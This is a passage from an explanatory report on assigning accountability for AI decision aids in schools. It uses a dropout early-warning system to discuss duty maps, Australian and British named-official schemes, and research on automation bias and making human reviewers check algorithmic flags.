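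The main weakness of a matrix is that it can record duties that nobody has the means to perform. A principal can put an A for "testing for bias" under the head of counselling, even if the head of counselling has never seen the error rates for different groups of students. The completed matrix won't show that this duty is unrealistic, so each A has to pass the four tests.

A standard matrix also has no place for the forum, the body entitled to demand an explanation of a decision. An A shows only who should give that explanation. A version of this problem appeared when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rewrote its matrix to include outside bodies. Those bodies were accountable for nothing and consulted on nothing, although every record was ultimately meant for them.

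Assignments also go out of date. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) requires an organisation to maintain them through system updates, staff handovers and reorganisations, and to have a procedure for settling disputes over who holds a duty. A school also cannot simply copy another organisation's matrix. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) leaves the cells of its template empty because the right entries may depend on the system.

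### A map for the early-warning system

A line of accountability links a duty to the role that answers for it and the forum that role answers to. The map below shows these lines for the illustrative school with 2,000 students and four counsellors. It assumes that the school's district buys the system from a supplier and employs a data lead to look after student records. The map is a proposal based on the four tests, and no district has tried it.

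| Duty | Who acts | Who answers | Forum | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to adopt | District staff compare systems | Superintendent | School board | Reasons, alternatives considered, supplier's test results |
| Target predicted | Supplier's designers and the head of counselling agree on a definition | Superintendent | School board | Definition of "dropout", including how it treats students who move away |
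| Threshold | Data lead works out the options | Principal | Superintendent | Flags and missed students under each option, reason for the choice |
| Data quality | Attendance clerks enter and correct records | Data lead | Superintendent | Log of errors, monthly spot checks |
| Testing for bias | Supplier tests before sale, outside evaluator repeats the test on local records | Superintendent | School board | Error rates for each group, changes made as a result |
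| Training | Supplier and head of counselling teach staff | Principal | Superintendent | Attendance list, answers to practice cases that include wrong flags |
| Individual decision | Counsellor | Counsellor | Head of counselling | Short note of what the counsellor knew and did |
| Override | Counsellor | Counsellor | Head of counselling | Reason for departing from the recommendation |
| Communication with the family | Counsellor calls or writes | Principal | District complaints panel | Copy of the notice, date of contact |
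| Monitoring | Data lead compares flags with outcomes each term | Superintendent | School board | Report covering false flags, missed students and complaints |
| Withdrawal | Principal can suspend the system at once | Superintendent | School board | Conditions for suspension written before launch, dated decision |

Counsellors answer for only two of the eleven duties, although they are the people families meet. If the principal forbids overrides, counsellors no longer have the authority to make individual decisions, and the principal should answer for those two duties instead.

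The evidence for the threshold could fit on one page. At the current threshold, the system flags 410 students and misses 60 of the 200 who will leave. Suppose a higher threshold would flag only 250, of whom 105 will leave. Counsellors would hold 125 fewer unnecessary meetings, but the system would miss 95 of the students who will leave instead of 60. A principal who chooses the higher threshold should write down that they accepted 35 more missed students in exchange for a caseload the counsellors could manage. If one of those students leaves, the superintendent can then ask the principal whether the choice was reasonable, instead of asking the counsellor, who received no flag, why they didn't act.

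Although the supplier acts in three rows, it answers in none because a family has no contract with it and cannot easily question it. The district has to answer to the family, even if it then demands an explanation from the supplier. The contract should therefore name someone at the supplier who answers to the district for how the software defines its target, which cut-offs the supplier has tested and how it tested for bias. If the district built the system itself, the head of its design team would answer directly to the superintendent for these things.

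Sometimes the school cannot change a designer's choice. If the supplier's software counts every student who moves away as a dropout, the superintendent can't fix the definition but can refuse to buy the product. The superintendent should therefore be accountable for understanding the definition and for accepting it.

The map also shows who would be accountable for the earlier hypothetical failure, in which a manager ignored two emails about missing attendance data. The data lead is responsible for data quality and would have to explain to the superintendent why the emails went unanswered. The counsellor would not be accountable, because the individual decision never arose.

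In several rows of the map, the people who check the system are not the people who build or run it. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that when AI agents operate scientific computers, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. The same reasoning applies to people, since a supplier that wants to sell its software has an interest in passing its own bias test. The map doesn't remove every such conflict, because the superintendent who chose the system also answers for monitoring it. The board should therefore sometimes hear directly from the outside evaluator.

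A full list of duties would also include responding to incidents, providing redress to users and notifying regulators. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, calls for someone to be responsible for each.

### Named officials in the Australian government

Australia's federal government already requires most of its departments and agencies to designate who is accountable for each AI use case, meaning each purpose for which an agency uses AI. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025, introduced this requirement.

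The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* describes two levels of accountability. One or more accountable officials answer for how the whole agency carries out the policy. They need enough authority and influence to do so, but they don't have to be technologists. One department chose its Chief Data Officer, according to a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics, part of the Australian National University. Below them, each use case has an owner, who must assess its likely effects, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary. Owners must have relevant expertise or be able to get it. The agency records each owner's name and email address, and the system's purpose and risk rating, in a register that it shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

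Registering uses instead of products would help schools, because one product can serve several purposes. When a system has several uses, the Digital Transformation Agency's rules let Australian agencies either treat them all as being as risky as the riskiest one or give each its own owner and entry. A college that uses a dropout score to offer tutoring might make the head of counselling the owner of that use. If the college later used the same score to decide who may take the next course, someone would have to register that new, riskier use and answer for it.

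The Australian standard allows agencies to split accountability for a use case between roles, such as a business manager and a technology manager. Within the Digital Transformation Agency, a system owner and an executive sponsor are jointly responsible for safe implementation. Involving both kinds of expertise is sensible, but if both answer for the same thing, each can assume the other has checked it. It would be safer to make the system owner answer for whether the system works as specified and the sponsor for whether the agency should use it.

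The standard also identifies who is responsible more clearly than it specifies the consequences they face. Officials must report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, but the report is not intended to stop an agency from proceeding with the use, and the standard does not specify what happens to an official who neglects the role. In Bovens's terms, much of this is reporting rather than accountability, although an official's superiors could still hold them to account.

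### Named managers in British finance

British financial firms have been naming accountable people for longer, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 when confidence in regulation was low after the financial crisis. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager under the regime, as the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains. Each named manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Managers must be able to show what they did to prevent a bad outcome, but they are not held responsible for every one that occurs.

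The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, commissioned the Mills Review to examine how AI will change retail finance. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that nobody who responded to the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, by the law firm TLT, summarises the range of arrangements the review described, from a person using AI as a tool to a person only watching it act. The regime works while AI only helps or advises, but the review warned that regulators may struggle to identify who was responsible once people only approve or observe what the AI does.

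An early-warning system is officially advisory, but a counsellor who clicks through a hundred flags without time to investigate them is closer to just approving them. TLT tells firms that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that they must also specify what that person should do, what information they get, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge or pass it upwards. A principal could set out each of these for the counsellors in a few sentences.

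It is less clear what a named manager has to understand about the technology. The regulators do not plan to introduce rules specific to AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so managers have to apply general rules. Another firm, HCR Law, asked whether a manager needs only a general understanding of a tool or must also know its more complex features. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. The lawyer David Rundle thought it did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

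A school can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down what each role must know. The principal in the map needs to know what share of flags are correct at their school, how many students the system misses and how to suspend it, but doesn't need to understand the software's code.

The other half of the regime requires firms to assess less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm, and to certify every year that they are fit for their roles. Firms with many such staff told the government that this meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. The government now intends to remove the requirement from legislation and, with the regulators, wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Many respondents were businesses with an interest in lighter rules, so their complaints don't prove that certificates are useless. Still,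 if a school had every teacher sign an annual statement about responsible AI use, the statement would probably become a formality.

| | Australian government | British finance | A school district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | An official for the agency and an owner for each use | Senior managers with stated responsibilities | One role for each duty |
| What they must do | Assess and monitor the use | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Take reasonable steps within their powers |
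| Who oversees the scheme | The agency, which shares its register centrally | The firm and its regulators | The superintendent and the board |
| Likely weakness | Owners may share the same duty | Assessments may become a formality | The board may be judging its own purchase |

Schools can easily adopt the register and the standard of reasonable steps, since neither needs a large staff. Approval by an outside regulator is harder to adopt. A school board can question or dismiss a superintendent, but the board often approved buying the system and may not want to hear that it works badly.

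### What boards and educators have to do

Guidance for school boards mostly sets out general aims. In *AI is not primarily a technology issue. It's a governance issue* (2026), Samira Sadeghi, director of trust governance at the Confederation of School Trusts, which represents groups of English state schools, argues that boards must make sure AI is safe, ethical and accountable, but do not need to be experts. Sadeghi also notes that suppliers are adding AI to products schools already use, often when the schools have not sought it.

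A board that considers AI only when it approves a purchase will therefore miss some systems. Its first task is to get a list of the AI systems its schools use, including features added by updates, with the name of a person accountable for each. The Australian register is a good model, and most of its fields would fit on one row of a spreadsheet.

Under the four tests, a board should answer for very little beyond that list and a few large decisions. It meets too rarely to know whether a counsellor handled a particular flag well. But it can refuse to approve a system that has not been evaluated, pay for counsellors to follow up the flags, and insist on seeing the monitoring report. If the board approves the software without funding the counsellors, it shares responsibility for the flags that nobody investigates.

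The *AI Framework for Educator Preparation*, guidance from the American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education, requires programmes that train educators to audit AI tools for bias and to keep human oversight central to high-stakes decisions. It assigns these duties to whole programmes, so each one would still have to decide who audits the tools and who reads the results.

The framework also supports a right to refuse particular AI tools, where feasible, on ethical, teaching or privacy grounds. This right would protect a counsellor who refuses to use an early-warning system because they think its risk scores are unfair. The counsellor would still have a duty to notice students in trouble, so the principal would have to agree on another method with them, such as a weekly look at the attendance register. The counsellor would be accountable for using that method.

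### Scapegoats and shared responsibility

Critics can reasonably object that naming one accountable person gives the organisation a scapegoat. After the algorithm-based A-level grades were withdrawn, the head of Ofqual resigned but the Education Secretary did not. If a district appointed an "AI lead" with no budget and no power to suspend anything, that person would be in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

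The objection is much stronger against a scheme that names one person for the whole system than against one that names a different role for each choice. If a map like this had existed in England in 2020, the Education Secretary would have answered for keeping the national distribution of grades stable, and Ofqual for using each school's past results to do it. Some respondents to the British government's consultation similarly warned that naming too few senior roles could leave gaps or place too much responsibility on the people in those roles.

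People also benefit from a formal chance to explain themselves. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a review of what accountability means in several fields, points out that this lets people cite mitigating circumstances when they have failed. A data lead who can show that the superintendent twice refused to fund spot checks has a good defence, and the superintendent then has to explain the refusals. To make that defence possible, a district should let people object in writing when they lack the means to perform a duty, and should require whoever assigned the duty to reply. This won't stop a determined superintendent from blaming a subordinate, but it will give the board evidence.

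The accountable role determines only who must give an explanation. Some object that naming one person misrepresents the facts because responsibility is shared, and they are right about moral responsibility. Several people could have prevented the armed response at Kenwood, and assigning roles in a table does not change that. The principal who answers for the threshold can tell the superintendent that the data lead miscalculated the options, and the data lead may then deserve most of the criticism.

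Sharing a duty can work better than giving it to one person, but not if each person leaves the work to the other, as the two reviewers did in the earlier example of false accusations. Suppose one data lead would forget the monitoring report in 10% of terms. Two people sharing the job would miss the report more often than that if each forgot independently in more than about 32% of terms, the square root of 10%. A district that wants to involve two people should therefore give each a separate task, such as preparing the report and checking it. Where a committee decides together, its chair can answer for it, as the Australian standard permits for accountable officials.

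### Schools without technical staff

A village school with 120 students may have a head teacher who also teaches, one part-time counsellor and an office administrator. It has no data lead, so these three people will share eleven duties. One person can hold many duties, but someone else should also check their work. Two neighbouring schools could check each other's records and decisions once a year.

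The knowledge test is harder to pass. With the same error rates and the same 10% dropout rate as the larger school, the system would flag about 25 students, of whom eight or nine would drop out. With so few flags, the share that are correct could easily range from about 15% to about 50% by chance, so the head teacher could monitor the system carefully for a year and still not know whether it works.

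Ten such schools using the same software would together have about 250 flags, which would narrow the range to roughly 28% to 40%. They could share the cost of an evaluator, or their district could do the analysis for them. Since the share of correct flags depends on how many students drop out, the evaluator should also report how often the system misses a future dropout and how often it flags a student who stays. Each school could then use its own dropout rate to estimate what share of its flags would be correct.

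Australia's standard lets owners rely on outside expertise, and a small school can reasonably do the same. The head teacher still has to be able to act on that advice, which means having the right to switch the system off without waiting for the district.

If nobody inside or outside the school can measure the system's errors, the head teacher cannot responsibly answer for adopting it. In a school of 120 students, a manual review may work well instead. The counsellor and teachers can go through the attendance register together every two weeks and discuss each student who has missed several days. They will often already know the reason.

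## How to hold reviewers accountable without making them defer

A counsellor who has the power, knowledge and time to check a flag may still follow it without checking. Having to justify decisions can make this more or less likely, depending on what counsellors are asked and when. Suppose a student drops out after a counsellor dismissed a flag. If the principal asks only why the counsellor ignored the system, other counsellors learn to follow it. If the principal regularly asks counsellors what they knew about a student and how they weighed it, whether or not they followed the flag, counsellors have a reason to check the attendance register before deciding.

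### When having to answer makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people more self-critical. This is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached a judgment than in the result, and have a legitimate reason to ask about their reasoning.

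Each condition rules out an easier response. People who know what the audience thinks can agree with it. People who learn about the audience only after deciding tend to look for arguments that support their decision. People can bluff an ignorant audience, and they may resist one that they think has no right to ask. When none of these responses will work, the best preparation is to imagine objections from several sides, which means looking for weaknesses in one's own judgment.

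Schools often violate these conditions without noticing. A principal who chose the early-warning system and praised it at a staff meeting has shown the counsellors which answer is welcome. If the principal asks questions only after a student has left school, the counsellors will defend the decisions they have already made.

It is hard to hide an audience's views outside a laboratory. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend time with pollsters, "whose job is essentially to read the public mood". In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. A principal can't hide having bought the software, but can tell counsellors that about two in three flags will be wrong, so that agreeing with the system no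 longer seems expected. The head of counselling, who did not buy the software, can ask the questions instead.

*Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) applies this research to schools. It lists four things that make people feel accountable: having an observer present, expecting that others can trace an action to them, expecting to have to give reasons, and expecting consequences to depend on an assessment. High-stakes testing in American schools relied on assessment and on tracing results to schools and teachers, but made little use of observers or reasons. A dashboard that ranked counsellors by how many of their students dropped out would repeat that pattern.

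Gill and colleagues describe a New York charter school that made more use of observers. Its teachers watched each other's lessons at least twice a week and gave written feedback. By the end of eighth grade, the school's first group of students was more than a year and a half ahead of similar students in maths. But the school also selected its teachers rigorously and paid them $125,000 a year, so nobody can tell how much the observation contributed.

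### Answering for the process or the outcome

Process accountability means having to answer for how one reached a decision. A counsellor might have to show, for example, that they checked the register and spoke to the student. Outcome accountability means having to answer for how the decision turned out, so the counsellor would have to explain how many of their flagged students left.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. Process accountability has led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities more accurately and persist less with failing investments. One suggested reason is that outcome accountability stresses people enough to make their thinking rigid, while process accountability reassures them that they will be safe if they use a defensible method.

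Outcomes also depend heavily on luck. Suppose two equally skilled counsellors each have 100 flagged students, and every student has a 34% chance of leaving. By chance alone, the number of students who leave will differ between the counsellors by five or more about half the time. A principal who praised one counsellor and questioned the other would often be responding to luck.

The case for process accountability is weaker for complicated judgments. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability consistently improved judgment in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to tasks that required people to consider how several pieces of information fit together. Deciding what nine absences mean for a student whose grandmother has just died is a task of this second kind, unlike adding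 up the absences.

Patil and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that participants in most of the experiments did not know which procedure their evaluators would approve of, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Real organisations usually publish the approved procedure. A counsellor with a form that reads "attendance checked, grades checked, context considered" can tick all three boxes without thinking any harder than before. The experiments are therefore better evidence for asking reviewers open questions than for giving them checklists.

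Tone may matter too. Patil and colleagues point out that asking people to justify their views signals less respect than asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". Many experiments gave people accountable for their process a respectful interview, but gave those accountable for outcomes only a score or a bonus. This may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

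In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) set out both sides of the choice between process and outcome accountability for American intelligence agencies. Process rules can degenerate into rituals meant to impress superiors. A record of outcomes can protect dissenters, because someone whose unpopular judgments keep proving right has evidence. But people also manipulate outcome measures. Managers at Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A counsellor under similar pressure might record a dropout as a transfer.

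A school can combine process and outcome accountability by asking each counsellor about process and the managers about outcomes. The principal who set the cut-off and the superintendent who chose the software can see what happened to all 410 flagged students, enough for luck to matter much less. Each counsellor's outcomes are still worth reviewing over several years, because a small minority of the bail judges described earlier did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a process review alone might not have identified them.

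### Experiments with automated aids

People can follow an aid they know to be unreliable even when better information is in front of them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students responded to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate.

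On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none. On six other occasions the aid failed to report an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Excessive trust does not easily explain these errors, because the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so a manager who looked only at total accuracy would not have noticed the new kind of error.

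In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such errors by varying what students using an automated aid were accountable for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. What a school holds reviewers accountable for may therefore matter as much as whether it holds them accountable at all. For example, a counsellor who is judged on how quickly they clear their list has little reason to check whether the list is right.

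In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professional airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already felt accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that a school could produce the same behaviour by telling staff they are accountable.

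*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their performance. With so few participants, the result is suggestive at best.

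More recent experiments have changed other parts of the reviewer's situation. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) changed how participants earned money. They reasoned that checking takes effort, which gives people a reason to defer even when nobody will blame them for overriding the algorithm.

Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *h* the chance that the person would be right after checking, *s* what is at stake for that person between a right and a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Following the AI is worth *a* × *s*, while checking is worth *h* × *s* − *c*. A self-interested person therefore follows the AI whenever

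*a* ≥ *h* − *c* / *s*.

Suppose a counsellor would be right 80% of the time after checking, the system is right 70% of the time, and a correct decision is worth 10 units. If checking takes 2 units of effort, following the system is worth 7 and checking is worth 6, so the counsellor follows the system even though it is less accurate. If checking takes only half a unit, it is worth 7.5 and the counsellor checks. In both cases, the counsellor knows how accurate the system is. A heavy caseload raises the effort of checking, *c*, and so encourages deference no matter how well the school trains its staff.

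To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence for each photograph, and could either accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned the same amount for any correct answer. A second group earned a bonus for each photograph they classified correctly themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus for this, but only when the AI had low confidence.

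| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonus on every image reduced reliance by more than 37 percentage points, but accuracy fell slightly. Some participants admitted choosing to solve problems only to collect the bonus and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus helped where people had something to contribute, but the overall gain was just one percentage point. Participants also reported more mental strain and completed fewer images.

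Schools pay fixed salaries and can't easily pay counsellors a few pence per flag. Holstein and colleagues also varied only pay, and didn't test the effect of having to explain a decision. Still, the experiment gives a principal reason to be wary of setting a target for overrides. Counsellors could meet the target by overriding flags at random, or by recording an independent review when they had only agreed with the screen.

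Other attempts had limited effects. In Malin and colleagues' recruitment experiment, described earlier, reminding people of their responsibility did not change how they benefited from looking at more information. In *Don't blame me*, the simulated drone study, an AI limited 274 people to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants felt less responsible and made better decisions only when a single action remained. How responsible staff say they feel is therefore poor evidence that their review works.

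### Whether human oversight protects anyone

The laws described earlier often treat human review as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise algorithms that governments perhaps should not use at all. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises his argument as a claim that such policies work as rubber stamps.

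A university could make this mistake with an AI detector that often flags honest students' work as AI-written. When students object, the university replies that a lecturer always makes the final decision. If lecturers rarely catch the detector's errors, their sign-off does more to defend the university's decision to buy the detector than to protect students from false accusations.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before putting it into use. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. For the detector, this would mean testing, before any student faces a hearing, whether lecturers can tell false accusations from true ones.

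Later work largely accepts this diagnosis. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's finding that oversight often becomes procedural, and the Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns of "procedural theater". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that oversight research usually focuses on the person operating the system. Even when a reviewer is careful, the person affected by the decision may have no real choice about it.

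Some researchers conclude, more hopefully, that institutions should make oversight work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and software design second. Sterz and colleagues set out the power, knowledge and self-control that an overseer needs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for effective oversight. On this view, a lecturer who accepts a detector's results without question may do so because they lack time, students' drafts or authority, all of which the university can provide.

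The child-welfare call screeners described earlier are also direct evidence against the strongest version of Green's claim. They were less likely to follow erroneous scores, apparently because they knew things about the families that the system did not. Human review can therefore work, but the bail judges show that it often doesn't, even among experienced professionals. Green's demand for evidence beforehand is reasonable for decisions such as misconduct findings, but excessive for a flag that leads only to a friendly conversation, where trying the system for a term is a low-risk way to get the evidence.

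### How many flags a counsellor can review

Reviewers need enough time to review carefully. Suppose a proper review of a flag, including checking the register and talking to a teacher, takes 15 minutes. Reviewing all 410 flags in the illustrative school would take about 102 hours. A counsellor with 20 hours could spend just under three minutes on each flag or review 80 of them properly.

If all four counsellors had 20 hours each, they could review 320 flags, leaving 90 unreviewed. The higher cut-off considered earlier produces 250 flags, which they could finish in 62.5 hours. A principal who chooses the lower cut-off without adding hours has decided that some flags will get no proper review, whatever the policy requires.

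In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) discuss software companies in which AI agents write code and people must approve it. They argue that once a system produces decisions much faster than a reviewer can understand them, reviewers keep signing but no longer know what they are signing. A responsibility vacuum exists when nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to understand it.

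Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more automated checks may not help. A code reviewer who is short of time will look at a green tick instead of the code, and extra ticks make this more tempting. The equivalent in a school would be adding a second risk score next to the first. If both scores use the same faulty attendance data, a counsellor who sees them agree will become more confident without having learned anything about the student.

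Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review collapses at some threshold, but they present no data and do not estimate where the threshold lies. A counsellor may still get something useful out of three minutes of review. They also limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, so it applies better to expulsions than to invitations to meet a counsellor.

They propose giving someone responsibility for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. In the illustrative school, a counsellor could answer for the 80 flags they reviewed, and the principal for how the school handled the rest. The principal might send the other families a general offer of help, or have counsellors review the highest-scoring flags first. The record should describe the remaining flags as unreviewed. Describing all 410 as "reviewed by a counsellor" would create the kind of safeguard that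 Green criticises.

A principal who answers for a batch depends on other people's summaries. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" to describe how assumptions and doubts can disappear as an analysis passes from one competent person to another. A data lead might write that 34% of flags were right last year, excluding students who moved away. The superintendent's briefing might shorten this to "a third of flags are right", and the board might hear only that the system "identifies at-risk students". Each summary is defensible, but the board could approve another year without knowing that students who moved away were left out. Hill's theory is conceptual and untested, but a school can guard against the problem with little effort by requiring anyone who repeats a figure to include its main limitation.

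### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

A reviewer who writes down their own view before seeing the algorithm's output cannot copy that view from it. The best evidence in education is Yan's experiment, in which trainee teachers who answered before seeing misleading advice copied it much less often than those who saw the advice first.

This measure works better for marking and AI detection than for early warning. A lecturer has to read an essay anyway, so noting a mark or a suspicion before opening the software takes only a moment. But a counsellor who receives a list of flagged students already knows what the system predicted. To hide the prediction, the school would have to mix in students without flags. Reviewing 40 of them at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, and since only about 4% of unflagged students leave, the counsellor would probably find one or two who need help.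 A school might do this once a year to check the system, but is unlikely to do it every week.

The first judgment should also be provisional. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions imply that people who commit to a position publicly may then defend it. A lecturer who has announced that an essay is honest may discount good evidence that it isn't. It is safer to keep the lecturer's first note private until the final decision, and to treat a change of mind as normal.

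### Showing predictions without recommendations

In Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they already had the risk prediction. A school that wants counsellors to use their own judgment could therefore show the prediction without adding "refer this student". A statement such as "34 of every 100 students with this flag leave" also makes it obvious that most flags are false, unlike a red "high risk" label.

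A prediction will still influence reviewers if the recommendation is removed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Showing several possible answers may not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This helped them considerably on the 46 questions the AI answered correctly, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

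*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Adding explanations did not make people more accurate than showing them just the AI's answer and confidence. A supplier that offers to explain every flag should therefore have to show that its explanations help counsellors reject false flags.

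### Requiring reasons for agreement too

Many systems require a reason only when someone overrides a recommendation, as Kentucky's law did. This makes agreeing quicker and creates a record only of disagreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements.

If writing a reason adds two minutes to a 15-minute review, a counsellor with 20 hours can review 70 flags instead of 80. The extra time is worthwhile only if the reasons are informative. "Consistent with risk score" is uninformative because it would fit any flag.

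Even a detailed reason may not be the real one, since people can invent a justification afterwards. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* considers the same problem for AI agents and proposes that their output include a reversal condition, which states what would have to be different for the conclusion to change. A counsellor could do the same by writing, "I called the student in because the nine absences were unexcused. If they had been excused, I would have waited." The head of counselling could then check the register and see whether the counsellor waited in other cases where the absences were excused. Nobody has tested this measure on school staff.

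### Equal blame for following and overriding

In the threshold model, an educator who wants to minimise blame overrides a recommendation only if its chance of being wrong exceeds *o* / (*o* + *f*), where *o* is the blame for wrongly overriding it and *f* is the blame for wrongly following it. If *o* and *f* are equal, the threshold is 0.5, however large they are.

| What the school does | *o* | *f* | Educator overrides above |
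|---|---|---|---|
| Blames wrong overrides most | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Blames wrongly following just as heavily | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Reduces the blame for a wrong override | 1 | 1 | 50% |

It is better to reduce the blame for wrongly overriding the algorithm than to increase the blame for wrongly following it. Blaming counsellors heavily for both mistakes would probably cause the stress that seems to make outcome accountability counterproductive, and might lead them to avoid difficult cases. A principal can protect reasoned overrides by promising in advance that nobody will be disciplined for an override that turns out badly if they checked the relevant facts and recorded a reason at the time.

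Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. In the earlier example, people discovered 80% of wrong overrides but only 20% of wrong decisions to follow. To raise that 20% to 80%, the school would have to recheck three quarters of the flags that counsellors had followed, even if every recheck revealed the mistake. Few schools could do that. Judging a wrong override a quarter as harshly would have the same effect on the threshold, since 80% × ¼ is 20%.

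A principal's promise may not survive a scandal. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame agencies for both false alarms and missed threats. A school that has failed to notice a student in danger will be tempted to punish the next reviewer who overrides a flag, and after a wrongful accusation it may punish the next one who follows a flag. The promise is more credible if the board adopts it before either happens.

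Reviewers should also get more blame for one mistake than the other when it is much worse for the student. If both mistakes drew equal blame, a counsellor who knew nothing else and cared only about blame would act only on flags with more than a 50% chance of being right. Most flags in the illustrative school are false, so the counsellor would ignore them all. Where missing a future dropout does far more harm than an unnecessary chat, carelessly overriding a flag deserves more blame than carelessly calling a meeting. With an AI detector, carelessly accusing a student deserves more blame than carelessly overriding a flag.

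Process accountability avoids much of this calculation. If the principal asks only whether the counsellor checked what they reasonably could and weighed the possible harms, a careful counsellor expects little blame either way and can choose whichever option seems better for the student.

### Planting known errors

A manager can test whether review works by giving reviewers some outputs the manager knows are wrong, as Skitka did. For an early-warning system, these could be old records with the names changed and a false flag added. They should be practice cases, so that no real family gets a call because of a test.

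The test must also include correct flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test of catching errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Otherwise, a counsellor who rejects every flag would get a perfect score.

A small test is a poor measure of an individual counsellor. A counsellor who catches half of all errors has a 34% chance of catching at least four of six planted errors, while one who catches 80% has a 10% chance of catching fewer than four. Pooling the results of four counsellors who each get six planted errors is more useful, because a team that catches half of all errors has about an 8% chance of catching at least 16 of the 24. If each counsellor also reviewed six correct flags, the test would take each of them three hours.

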